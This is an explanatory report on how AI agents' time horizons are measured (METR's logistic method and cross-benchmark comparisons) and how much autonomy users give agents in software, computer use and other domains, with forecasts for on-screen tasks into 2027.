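# AI agent time horizons by domain and where agents are given autonomy

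## How time horizons and deployed autonomy are measured

An AI agent is an AI model equipped with tools, so that it can run code, edit files, send messages or operate a program on a screen as well as produce text. People give agents far more freedom in some kinds of work than in others, and two tasks of equal length help illustrate the difference. The first is a small programming job, writing a script that converts data files from one format to another by inferring the rules from examples. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that such a job takes a person 56 minutes. The second is an imaginary office job in which a clerk uses a mouse and keyboard to copy the amounts from a stack of supplier invoices into an accounting program, then corrects the entries that do not match.

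Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that software accounts for nearly half of the actions taken by its customers' agents, more than any other field. A firm might keep other work, such as processing invoices, with a clerk for several reasons. The agent may be bad at the job, or it may be good enough but have no login for the accounting program. The firm may also refuse to use an agent that has both the skill and the login, because paying the wrong supplier costs more than rerunning a script that crashed. The question is whether people give agents the most autonomy where agents can complete the longest tasks, and which of these reasons limits their use elsewhere.

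### The 50% time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon in a paper by Kwa and colleagues. An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

To estimate an agent's time horizon, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. The agent then attempts each task several times, and METR marks each attempt as a pass or a fail. METR then fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from how long the task takes a human. In March 2026 the suite had about 230 tasks,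 which take humans from one second to more than 20 hours.

The curve is a logistic one. METR (2026) sets it out in a March note on its modelling assumptions, and with a logarithm to base 2 it reads:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β × log₂(h / t)

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and h is the 50% horizon. The left side is the log-odds of success. When a task is exactly as long as the horizon, the right side is zero, so p is one half. METR's formula doesn't state the base of the logarithm. With base 2, the slope, β, is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. A different base would change the value of β but not the curve.

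If β = 0.6 and an agent has a 12-hour horizon, each doubling of task length multiplies its odds of success by about 0.55. The agent succeeds at about 65% of 6-hour tasks and 35% of 24-hour tasks, and it has about a 90% chance of finishing the 56-minute script. If its horizon for work on screen is 50 times shorter, or about 14 minutes, its chance of finishing the 56-minute invoice job is about 24%. The factor of 50 is a moderate choice, since METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of the measure, puts horizons for visual computer use 40 to 100 times below those for software.

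### Horizons at higher success rates

Succeeding half the time is a poor standard for most work, but the same formula gives the horizon at any other success rate. For 80%, the odds of success must be 4 to 1. The natural logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and dividing it by 0.6 gives 2.3 doublings, so the task must be about one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon. For 99%, the odds must be 99 to 1, which takes 7.7 doublings, so the task must be about 1/200 as long as the 50% horizon.

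| Success rate | Agent with a 12-hour horizon | Domain with a horizon 50 times shorter |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours | 14 minutes |
| 80% | 145 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 99% (extrapolated) | 3.6 minutes | 4 seconds |

The slope of 0.6 is a round figure consistent with METR's results, since Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. Individual models can differ from it considerably. Claude Opus 4.6 has a measured 50% horizon of almost exactly 12 hours, but METR's fit implies an 80% horizon of only about 70 minutes, half the figure in the table. Some of that gap comes from the method, because a few failures on very easy tasks flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% horizon. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell to 9 hours and its 80% horizon rose to more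 than 2 hours. METR also tried a version with one common slope for all models, which predicted held-out tasks best. It gives Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes and an 80% horizon of roughly 95 minutes, a ratio of about five, which is within the range Kwa and colleagues found.

The bottom row of the table is much less reliable than the others. METR does not measure a 99% horizon, and the figures of 3.6 minutes and 4 seconds are extrapolated from the logistic curve, beyond where the data can test it. The January note estimates that a real measurement would need about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. Nearly all of the tasks would also have to be free of faults, because if 2% were broken, no model could score above 98%, and every model's 99% horizon would be zero.

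Other curves fit the same data about as well but give very different 99% horizons. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord first proposed that agents fail at a constant rate for each minute of human work. That would put the 99% horizon at one seventieth of the 50% horizon, or about 10 minutes for the 12-hour agent. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord now accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton in which the failure rate falls as a task proceeds, so that agents do worse on short tasks than a constant rate implies. Hamilton's curve fits slightly less well than METR's and puts the 99% horizon at one twentieth of METR's figure, which would reduce 3.6 minutes to about 11 seconds. Requiring very high reliability clearly shortens the horizon enormously, but the size of the drop is not known to within a factor of ten.

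A single slope may also fit poorly in the middle of the range. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty for AI hardly rose across tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, and rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. Extending a horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If other domains have similar flat stretches, a model with a horizon 50 times shorter is not necessarily 50 times further from being useful.

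Even the 50% figures are imprecise. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. In May 2026 it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. In November 2026 it published a new assessment, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a second-hand account based on an MIT Technology Review article, reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

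Such tasks matter because most tasks in the older suite are self-contained, with a clear goal and an automatic score. When METR tried agents on six issues from its own code repository, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the repository's maintainers, and the agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. One issue involved adding simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer five minutes and a contractor more than an hour and a half. The models never completed it in about 30 runs. A one-hour horizon therefore corresponds more closely to an hour of work by a new hire than by an established employee.

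Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing from data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally that time horizons are far shorter on real work than on benchmarks. He argues from the same data that extrapolations of METR's trend overstate real-work horizons more every month. His argument applies more to forecasts than to the definition of a time horizon. An agent may also fall short on real work either because the model is weak or because nobody gave it what an employee knows.

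### Four measures of deployed autonomy

Deployed autonomy is how much an agent in real use decides and does without a person directing or approving each step. It depends on the user and the product as well as the model, so no test can establish it, and the evidence has to come from records of use. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed evidence, drawn from its own customers' use of Claude Code, its coding agent, and its public API, through which other firms build products on Claude. Privacy rules kept Anthropic's staff from reading the records, so it had Claude classify them.

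The broadest measure is a domain's share of tool calls. A tool call is one action an agent takes through software, such as running a command or sending a message. Anthropic sampled 998,481 of them from its API, across thousands of customers. This measure gives more weight to work that needs many small steps. An agent that repeatedly edits a file for an hour makes far more calls than one that settles a customer's complaint with a single refund, though the refund may involve more discretion. Anthropic also cannot link API calls into sessions, so the share measures how much agents act in a domain, but not how many agents there are or how long each works alone.

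Anthropic measures run time per turn in Claude Code, where it can follow a session from start to finish. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn took about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Run time is a poor measure of difficulty, since a faster model shortens the turn and a slow test suite lengthens it. It also can't be used to compare domains, because people use Claude Code overwhelmingly for software. Anthropic has since analysed about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, up to April 2026, but these also come from Claude Code.

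Estimates of human involvement, which seems the most direct measure of autonomy, can err in both directions. Anthropic estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of API tool calls. In its own checks, Claude was nearly always right when it found nobody involved but sometimes reported a person where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of involvement as upper bounds. Those checks could not catch the opposite error, because a customer's staff may review the agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. The measure also treats very different kinds of involvement alike. Experienced Claude Code users approved fewer actions one by one than newcomers but interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns against 5%. A yes-or-no measure would miss this change in how they supervised the agent.

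Anthropic also had Claude rate the autonomy of each tool call from 1 to 10, with low scores for following explicit instructions and high scores for operating independently. The scores allow comparisons between groups of actions, but a 6 has no meaning by itself. They also don't measure how hard or important the work is. Routine checks that a computer system is still running averaged 8.0 and automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2. Some high-scoring actions may not come from real deployments, because Anthropic cannot distinguish live actions from those simulated in security tests.

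*Measuring AI Agent Autonomy* proposes scoring an agent's autonomy by inspecting its orchestration code, the program that connects a model to its tools and runs it. This is cheaper and safer than observing the agent at work, and it doesn't require watching users. Inspection can show how much freedom a developer built in, but not how much of it a user allows at a given time.

### Why run time is not a horizon

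The difference between the longest turns in Claude Code and METR's time horizon is not a measure of unused capacity, though Anthropic comes close to treating it as one. It compares a 99.9th-percentile turn of about 42 minutes with METR's estimate of nearly 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic warns that the two are not directly comparable, but still concludes that together they suggest people allow agents less autonomy than the agents could handle.

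A time horizon is not directly comparable to an agent's run time, because the horizon measures how long a person would need for a task and run time measures how long the agent took. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents work at several times human speed on the tasks they complete. An agent seven times as fast as a person would finish a five-hour task in about 43 minutes, so the longest turns in Claude Code, at about 42 minutes, would already be at the horizon, with no unused capacity. At twice human speed, those turns would correspond to less than an hour and a half of human work, leaving a large gap. Estimating unused capacity from run times therefore requires knowing the agent's speed on the particular tasks.

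Turns also end for reasons that METR's tests exclude, such as a user interrupting or the agent asking which of two designs to follow. One long task can therefore be split into a dozen short turns, so the median turn of 45 seconds is not evidence that people give agents only very small tasks. A fair comparison would require knowing how long the delegated tasks would take a person, whereas turn length measures only how long the agent runs.

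### Three limits and what each predicts

Three limits could explain why the invoices are left with the clerk. Under a capability limit, people don't use agents in a domain because the agents fail too often at its tasks. Under an integration limit, agents could do the tasks but lack the access, context, tools or reorganised workflow they need. Under a stakes limit, agents could do the tasks, but the consequences of an error, or a rule about errors, keep people in charge. Agent use would respond differently to change under each limit.

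| | When models improve | When access improves | When errors become cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability limit | Use rises, soon after better models arrive | Little change | Little change while most attempts fail |
| Integration limit | Little change, unless the new model can work with existing programs as they are | Use rises, even with the same model | Little change |
| Stakes limit | Little change until reliability meets the demand, and none if a rule forbids use | Little change | Use rises, even with the same model |

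Anthropic applied a version of the capability test to its own data. The longest turns in Claude Code lengthened smoothly between October and January, with no jumps when new models came out, and Anthropic infers that capability alone did not drive the change. This is reasonable but weak evidence, because users may need weeks to discover what a new model can do, which would smooth out a real effect of capability. The mix of users was also changing. After mid-January, the longest turns became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled.

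There are signs that integration limits agents even in coding, where they are best connected. When Claude Code stopped on its own, 12% of the stops were to request missing credentials or access. Users most often interrupted it to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions). Integration limits are not clearly separate from capability limits. A model that could operate any program through the screen as well as a clerk would need no special connection to the accounting system, so progress in computer use could remove that integration limit.

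Stakes depend on both the damage an error does and the time and skill a person needs to check an agent's work. Anthropic points out that people can run code to see whether it works, while checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort. Even in software, the speed and consistency of checking depend on who does it. In METR's trial on its own repository, maintainers took 3.5 minutes on average to judge a solution and largely agreed with one another, with correlations of 88 to 91%. Contractors took 8 minutes, and their correlations were only 50 to 60%.

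### Why stakes and capability are hard to separate

Suppose a success saves labour worth V, a failure costs L, and nobody checks the work. Delegation then pays when the odds of success, p / (1 − p), exceed L / V. The agent must succeed more than 80% of the time if a failure costs 4 times what a success saves, and more than 99% of the time if it costs 99 times as much. The worked example uses these same success rates, so its formula also gives the longest task worth delegating, which is the 50% horizon shortened by a factor that depends on L / V and the slope.

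An agent might have a 12-hour horizon in one domain, where a failure costs 99 times what a success saves, and an 18-minute horizon in another, where a failure costs 4 times what a success saves. The longest task worth delegating would be about 3.6 minutes in both. Usage records would look the same, even though the agent's horizon, METR's measure of capability, is 40 times longer in the first domain. Managers in the first domain would probably say that the work is too risky for an agent, and managers in the second that the agent is not good enough, but both explanations would be true in both domains.

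On the logistic curve, lowering the required success rate from 99% to 80% lengthens the tasks an agent can take on by a factor of about 40, almost as much as the 50-fold gap between software and the slower domain. For better models to produce the same gain, the horizon would have to double a little over five times. That takes about three years at the seven-month doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found for 2019 to 2025, or under two years at the four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives.

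If checking catches every failure, a failed attempt wastes only the time spent checking it. Delegation then saves time on average when the success rate p exceeds C / V, where C is the time a check takes and V is the time a person would need to do the task. For an issue that takes a maintainer 20 minutes to fix and 3.5 to check, a success rate of 18% is enough. The logistic curve reaches that rate on tasks about six times as long as the 50% horizon. People could therefore delegate much of their software work to agents even if horizons there were no longer than in other domains, because bad work is quick to catch.

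Tasks of equal length are not equally likely to succeed, although the analysis above treats them as if they were. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, around GPT-5's 50% horizon, the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm that learned which tasks fell in the reliable third could delegate much longer work than the table's 99% row allows, although a handful of successes per task cannot show that the true rate is 99%. Learning to sort the tasks takes experience, so use could grow for a long time even if the model and the consequences of errors stayed the same. Separating the effect of stakes from that of capability requires holding one of them constant. A study could test the same model on equally hard tasks where mistakes have more or less serious consequences, or introduce a better model into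 a workflow where those consequences stay the same.

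## METR's comparison of time horizons across nine benchmarks

In the invoice example, the agent's horizon for work on screen was 50 times shorter than its horizon for software. Ratios of that size come from *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, by Kwa and Cheng, which METR published in July 2025. It was the first systematic attempt to compare software, mathematics, science questions, computer use, video and driving on one scale, based on how long the tasks take humans. It describes the models of mid-2025, and agents have improved a great deal since, but people still quote its ratios as current. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* did so in November 2026.

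Kwa and Cheng used nine benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Published results for most benchmarks are far less detailed than METR's data for its own software suite, often giving only one percentage per model, so Kwa and Cheng needed a way to convert a percentage into a time horizon.

### From a published score to a horizon

METR's logistic curve has two unknowns for each model, the horizon and the slope. For benchmarks that report success separately for easy, medium and hard tasks, Kwa and Cheng estimated both by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the published scores most probable. Suppose the three groups take people 1, 4 and 16 minutes. Scores of 77%, 50% and 23% would give a horizon of 4 minutes and a slope of 0.6. Scores of 60%, 50% and 40% would give the same horizon but a slope of 0.2.

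A single overall score cannot determine both the slope and the horizon, so when that was all they had, Kwa and Cheng assumed a slope of 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would reproduce the score. For example, suppose a model scores 62% on an invented benchmark with three tasks, again of 1, 4 and 16 minutes. A first guess of 4 minutes gives too low a score and a second guess of 16 minutes gives too high a score, so the next guess would be in between.

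| Horizon tried | 1-minute task | 4-minute task | 16-minute task | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | 77% | 50% | 23% | 50% |
| 16 minutes | 92% | 77% | 50% | 73% |
| 8 minutes | 86% | 65% | 35% | 62% |

The model's horizon is therefore 8 minutes if the slope is 0.6. It would be 13 minutes with a slope of 0.3 and about 7 minutes with a slope of 1.2, so a wrong guess about the slope changes this estimate fairly little. The guess matters much more when the score is low. Had the model scored 12%, the same three slopes would give horizons of 2 seconds (for 0.3), 16 seconds (for 0.6) and 38 seconds (for 1.2). When the score is near 50%, the horizon falls within the range of task lengths that the benchmark tested, but at 12% it falls below the shortest task, and the estimate of how far below depends entirely on the assumed curve.

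### Horizons and growth rates in mid-2025

In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, doubling every 2 to 6 months. On OSWorld and WebArena, two benchmarks of computer and web use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter, or 1 to 2.5 minutes for a software horizon of 100 minutes. Horizons on these two benchmarks were growing at a similar rate, about two years behind.

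Mathematics and science questions had time horizons of the same order as software tasks, so software was not an outlier. If horizon length alone decided where people use agents, they should use them about as much in science and mathematics as in software. The concentration of agents' work in software is therefore evidence against that explanation. The comparison is a little unfair, because exam questions include all the information needed to answer them and end with an answer, whereas working scientists spend much of the day on tasks that nobody could write down as a question.

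Small differences between domains mean little in this kind of data. METR's January 2026 update of the software suite added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 (METR, 2026). The horizon of one GPT-4 version fell by 57% and that of GPT-5 rose by 55%, mostly because of the new tasks and random variation between runs. If changing the tasks within one domain can move a horizon by a factor of two, a twofold gap between two domains could easily result from the choice of tasks in their benchmarks, but a 40-fold gap is much too large to explain this way.

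Kwa and Cheng found that the horizon of Tesla's self-driving software doubled about every 20 months, or 0.6 times a year. At that rate, it grows about 3.5-fold in three years. The horizon for software tasks would grow more than 300-fold in the same period at METR's post-2023 doubling time of 131 days. The driving trend comes from one company's system and does not cover driverless taxi services, so it can't show whether progress is slow across driving or only at Tesla. Even a long 50% horizon would be little evidence that the driver could stop watching the road.

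### Where length is a poor measure of difficulty

A time horizon only makes sense if longer tasks are harder. This wasn't true for two of the measures that Kwa and Cheng examined. One was video length, in a test where models answer questions about videos. The models' success hardly varied with the length of the video, so answering more than half the questions about videos of around an hour doesn't show that they have a time horizon of at least an hour. Video length measures the amount of material, not the work needed to answer a question. A person can search a transcript for what a speaker said about a topic and answer in a few minutes, whether the recording lasts ten minutes or sixty.

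The other was the price of freelance programming jobs. Price predicted models' success too weakly to serve as a measure of length. Clients generally pay more for more work, but the price also depends on how urgently they want the job done, how much money they have and how many freelancers are bidding.

When the slope is near zero, the horizon is almost arbitrary. If a model answers 62% of questions about one-minute videos and 60% of questions about one-hour videos, extending the curve until it crosses 50% gives a horizon of about 40,000 years. If the same model had scored 49% and 47%, its horizon would be 8 seconds. The scores differ by only 13 percentage points at each length, and the two results would mean much the same to anyone using the model.

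This is part of a more general objection in the essay *The "Length" of "Horizons"*, which questions whether horizon length is suited to comparing AI across a wide range of domains and calls even "coding" and "computer use" strange concepts to measure. Video and freelance prices show that the worry is justified for some domains. The published data allow a more direct check for computer use.

### Reproducing the computer-use gap

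*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has 369 tasks on a real Linux desktop, with ordinary programs for spreadsheets, documents, email, images and web browsing. Computer science students who had not seen the tasks or the software before attempted every task. They succeeded 72% of the time, with a median time of 112 seconds. The best model of early 2024 succeeded 12% of the time.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later put the best systems' score at a little over 40%. In a rough calculation that assumes every task took the median 112 seconds, a score of 42% and a slope of 0.6 imply a horizon of about 77 seconds. OpenAI's o3, a leading model of spring 2025, had a software horizon of 94 minutes on METR's original suite, which is 73 times as long. On the revised suite, its horizon is 121 minutes, or 94 times as long. Both ratios fall within METR's range of 40 to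 100.

The assumed slope hardly affects this result, because 42% is close to 50%. A slope of 0.3 would give a horizon of 53 seconds, and o3's original figure would be about 106 times as long. A slope of 1.2 would give 93 seconds and a ratio of about 61.

The assumed slope barely affects METR's finding about the size of the gap between computer use and software, but it matters much more for the finding that the two are improving at similar rates. The number of doublings between two scores is the change in log-odds divided by the slope. Computer-use scores rose from 12% to 42% in roughly a year. With a slope of 0.6, that is 2.7 doublings, or one every four or five months, close to the rate in software. A slope of 0.3 would give 5.5 doublings, and a slope of 1.2 only 1.4.

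Xie and colleagues published enough detail for a crude estimate of the real slope. GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, succeeded on 16.8% of tasks that took a person under a minute, 13.1% of those that took one to three minutes, and 4.6% of those that took longer. If typical times in the three groups were about 35, 105 and 400 seconds, the slope from the first group to the last is about 0.4, somewhat lower than 0.6. The estimate comes from a single weak model, and the benchmark's 30 impossible tasks, on which an agent succeeds by giving up, may distort it. If the real slope is closer to 0.4, computer use was improving faster than METR thought.

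*OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a newer test, also finds that task length explains only part of the difficulty. In it, 76% of the tasks that are hard for people are also hard for agents, but so are 44% of the tasks that people find easy. Longer tasks take agents more steps. The paper concludes that trends from software tasks carry over only partially to computer use, because what an agent must see and interact with also affects its success. Agents still fail more often on longer tasks, as a time horizon requires. A time horizon for computer use is therefore usable as an average, but it is much less reliable for predicting success on a particular task than the single figure suggests.

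### How long the tasks take people

The human times are another weak point. For computer use, Kwa and Cheng relied on the lengths of demonstrations instead of timing professionals on unfamiliar tasks. Someone demonstrating a task may already know which menu to open, and would then finish sooner than a newcomer. This matters because doubling every human time doubles the horizon. In METR's repository trial, the smallest difference between contractors and maintainers was a factor of 5. If the demonstrations had understated a newcomer's time by that much, the true gap would be a factor of 8 to 20 rather than 40 to 100.

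Such a large correction looks unlikely for OSWorld, at least. The students in Xie and colleagues' study were newcomers, and their median time produces a gap of about the same size. If anything, they may have been too slow. Epoch AI, which reviewed the benchmark, suspects that many of the longest times come from people working out how to use unfamiliar programs, such as the image editor GIMP. An office worker who uses the program every day would need less time, which would make the agents' horizon even shorter.

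The times for WebArena are less certain. In *WebArena*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) had five graduate students do a sample of the tasks, which took them 110 seconds on average. Xie and colleagues timed people on 100 WebArena tasks and found a median of 35 seconds. The figures differ partly because a few slow attempts raise an average more than a median, but the choice of figure still changes any WebArena time horizon by a factor of about three.

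### Inaccurate clicks and what remains without them

METR's January 2026 note on the limits of time horizons attributes the short horizons in visual computer use partly to poor perception. Xie and colleagues found strong signs of this in 2024, when they examined 550 failed attempts by GPT-4V agents and saw inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75% of them. The agent often wrote a correct plan but clicked in the wrong place. This might open an advertisement or another program, and the agent couldn't get back. On 28 tasks that the agent completed about half the time, moving or shrinking the window, or cluttering the screen with other programs, cut its success rate by 60 to 80%.

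If clicking were the only problem, much of the gap would come from the agent's tools. A developer could give the agent a text description of the screen or connect it directly to the program, and its time horizon might rise from one minute to an hour without a better model. In the terms used for the invoices, the gap would be mainly an integration limit.

Xie and colleagues tested part of this idea by giving models the accessibility tree, a text list of the names, positions and sizes of the items on screen, originally meant for software such as screen readers. GPT-4 succeeded on 12.2% of tasks using this list, compared with 5.3% for GPT-4V using screenshots alone. The higher rate was still 60 percentage points below people's. On office programs, GPT-4 with the list succeeded on only 3.6% of tasks, compared with 72% for people. The test doesn't fully remove the clicking problem, since the model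 still had to turn the listed positions into mouse actions.

WebArena more completely removes the difficulty of clicking in the right place. It provides working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's management pages. The agents tested received each page as text, with a number attached to every button and link, and clicked by naming the number. GPT-4 still succeeded on 14.4% of the tasks, compared with 78% for people.

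METR has also measured GPT-4, so these results allow a rough comparison of the same model family in two domains that isn't affected by differences in vision. With a slope of 0.6, a score of 14.4% corresponds to a WebArena horizon of about 14 seconds if tasks take people 110 seconds, or under 5 seconds if they take 35. GPT-4's software horizon on METR's revised suite is about 3.5 minutes, 15 to 47 times as long. The WebArena estimate is very sensitive to the slope because the score is so low, but it still suggests a large gap between the domains even when the agent did not need to see the screen or aim a mouse.

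Some of the remaining failures had little to do with vision or length. Zhou and colleagues had told their agents to stop if a task was impossible, and GPT-4 wrongly declared 55% of the possible tasks impossible. Deleting that instruction raised its overall score from 11.7% to 14.4%. GPT-4 was also inconsistent across near-identical tasks. It completed every version in just four of 61 groups of tasks that differed only in details such as a name. Better mouse control would not help an agent that can copy one project on a code-hosting site but has trouble keeping track of its work when it must copy every project belonging to one owner.

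These failures come from 2023 and 2024 models. Kwa and Cheng's headline comparison covers newer models, which may have failed for other reasons. But the older results show that text access alone was not enough at the time, so a capability limit explains at least part of the gap.

### Flaws in the benchmarks

Errors in the benchmarks explain some of the shortfall. Epoch AI's review found serious errors, such as a wrong answer in the scoring key, in about 10% of OSWorld tasks. If no agent could pass those tasks, a score of 42% would be about 47% on the valid ones. The horizon in the calculation above would then rise from 77 to 96 seconds, which is a small change compared with a 40- to 100-fold gap. WebArena also needed repairs, and *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses a later release, WebArena-Verified, which has audited tasks and reference answers and more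 reproducible scoring.

A different flaw makes agents look better at computer use than they are. According to Epoch AI, about 15% of OSWorld tasks need only a terminal, where the user types commands, and in another 30% an agent can replace much of the clicking with short programs. One task is to fill each blank cell in a spreadsheet range with the value above it. A person would use the mouse, but an agent can write a few lines of Python. In almost half the benchmark, then, agents can rely on writing commands or code, the skill in which they have the longest horizons. Their horizon on tasks that can only be done on screen was probably shorter than METR's figure.

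OSWorld's developers also keep correcting its tasks. In July 2025, the month of METR's study, they changed most of the instructions and scoring programs, and they have since changed about another 10% of the instructions. These repairs improve the benchmark but make comparisons over time unreliable, since a model may score higher than its predecessor only because a broken task was fixed. About 10% of the tasks depend on live websites, which can change without warning. All these changes undermine the estimated growth rate much more than the estimated gap.

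### Which tasks become benchmarks

Kwa and Cheng warned that benchmarks favour tasks that are cheap to run and score. Their two benchmarks with short horizons both test computer use, and they had no comparable benchmark for negotiating a contract, running a warehouse or managing staff. The apparent split between many domains with long horizons and a few with short ones may therefore reflect what researchers can test cheaply. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. It also reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

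There is reason to expect the missing domains to have shorter horizons on average. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* cites a rule, proposed by Wei in 2025, that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how easily the result can be verified. If the rule is roughly right, developers can most easily train models on the same tasks that make convenient benchmarks, so a collection of benchmarks will overstate what agents can do elsewhere.

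Easy verification helps developers train agents, which lengthens time horizons, and helps users catch mistakes, which makes them more willing to delegate. Time horizons and deployed autonomy could therefore rise and fall together across domains even if users paid no attention to horizons. Finding both long horizons and heavy use in software would be weak evidence that the long horizons caused the heavy use.

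### What a two-year lag predicts for 2027

If computer use stays two years behind software, computer-use horizons in 2027 should match software horizons in 2025. METR's revised software horizons for 2025 range from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November. The last column below applies each horizon to the 56-minute invoice job, with a slope of 0.6.

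| Software model | Software horizon | Computer use reaches it in | Chance of finishing the invoice job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | February 2027 | 51% |
| o3 | 121 minutes | April 2027 | 66% |
| GPT-5 | 214 minutes | August 2027 | 76% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 320 minutes | November 2027 | 82% |

The predicted 50% horizon for on-screen tasks is therefore about one hour in early 2027 and a little over five hours by the end of the year. At an 80% success rate, the predicted horizons at the same two points are about 12 minutes and one hour. The uncertainty is wide, since METR's interval for Opus 4.5 alone runs from 170 to 729 minutes. In March 2026, METR corrected a curve-fitting mistake, which lowered its horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

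The assumption of a constant lag is more doubtful than any of these figures. If two quantities double at the same steady rate, both the lag and the ratio between them stay constant. If growth speeds up, at most one of them can. A two-year lag means a ratio of 13 if software horizons double every 196 days, as they did on average from 2019 to 2025. The ratio is 48 at METR's post-2023 doubling time of 131 days, and about 300 at its post-2024 doubling time of 89 days. Only the 131-day doubling time fits METR's finding of both a two-year lag and a ratio of 40 to 100.

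By early 2026, the two assumptions already gave different estimates. Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, has a software horizon of about 12 hours. A constant ratio of 40 to 100 would put its computer-use horizon at 7 to 18 minutes. A constant two-year lag would put it at under 4 minutes, the software horizon of the GPT-4 version that was current in February 2024. The table is therefore the more cautious forecast as long as growth in the software horizon keeps accelerating, but it is too optimistic if problems specific to computer use slow progress there.

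The original OSWorld's tasks are too short to test this prediction. An agent with a one-hour horizon should complete about 95% of two-minute tasks, and one with a five-hour horizon about 99%, but the benchmark's faulty tasks may limit both to around 90%. A test requires on-screen tasks that take between one and several hours for people who are skilled with the software but new to the task.

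## Later tests of computer use, web, cyber and office work

A forecast that computer use trails software by two years needs a current horizon for each, and the software horizon has become hard to measure. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was about 12 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a stronger Anthropic model. METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours, and this model's horizon is at or beyond that limit, so it is safest to treat it as at least 16 hours.

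The limit comes from a shortage of long tasks. Of the 228 tasks in the suite, 31 take people eight hours or more. METR has measured human times for only five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. When a model passes most of the long tasks, there are few failures from which to work out the task length at which its success rate drops to 50%, and a few wrong estimates can move the result by many hours.

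METR tries to extend the range in its November update, by Kinniment and colleagues. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report by The Information on GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September. According to the report, the model can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this length doubles every 3.6 months. The figure is third-hand, but it fits the older data. An increase from 12 hours in February to 40 hours in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months.

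The working-week figure applies to work that a program can check. The same update also included tasks that require judgement, chosen for their relevance to AI research. In one of these, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America.

### Short tasks on screen

On short computer tasks, the best agents now succeed more often than the people researchers first tested. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scores 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, the repaired version of the original benchmark. *OSWorld-Pro* (Dong, 2026) reports 83.4% on OSWorld for the newer Claude Opus 5. The students in Xie and colleagues' study scored 72%, though they worked on the 2024 versions of the tasks, in programs they had never used. Progress was still slower than Epoch AI predicted in 2025, when it expected a score above 85% by the end of that year.

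OSWorld provides only a score, but the calculation that converted a score of 42% to a horizon of 77 seconds also applies here. With two-minute tasks and a slope of 0.6, a score of 83.5% implies a horizon of about 12 minutes. If a tenth of the tasks are faulty and no agent can pass them, the score on the valid tasks is about 93% and the horizon is about 36 minutes. When scores are this close to the maximum, flaws in the benchmark can affect the estimated horizon as much as differences between agents do.

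Dong's own test measures an agent's progress through a task as well as the final result. It divides more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and uses AI judges to decide which subgoals an agent has met. Opus 5 scores 75.7% on it. The failures Dong identifies in various models include mistaken clicks, which were the main problem in 2024, and actions unrelated to the current subgoal.

### Longer tasks on screen

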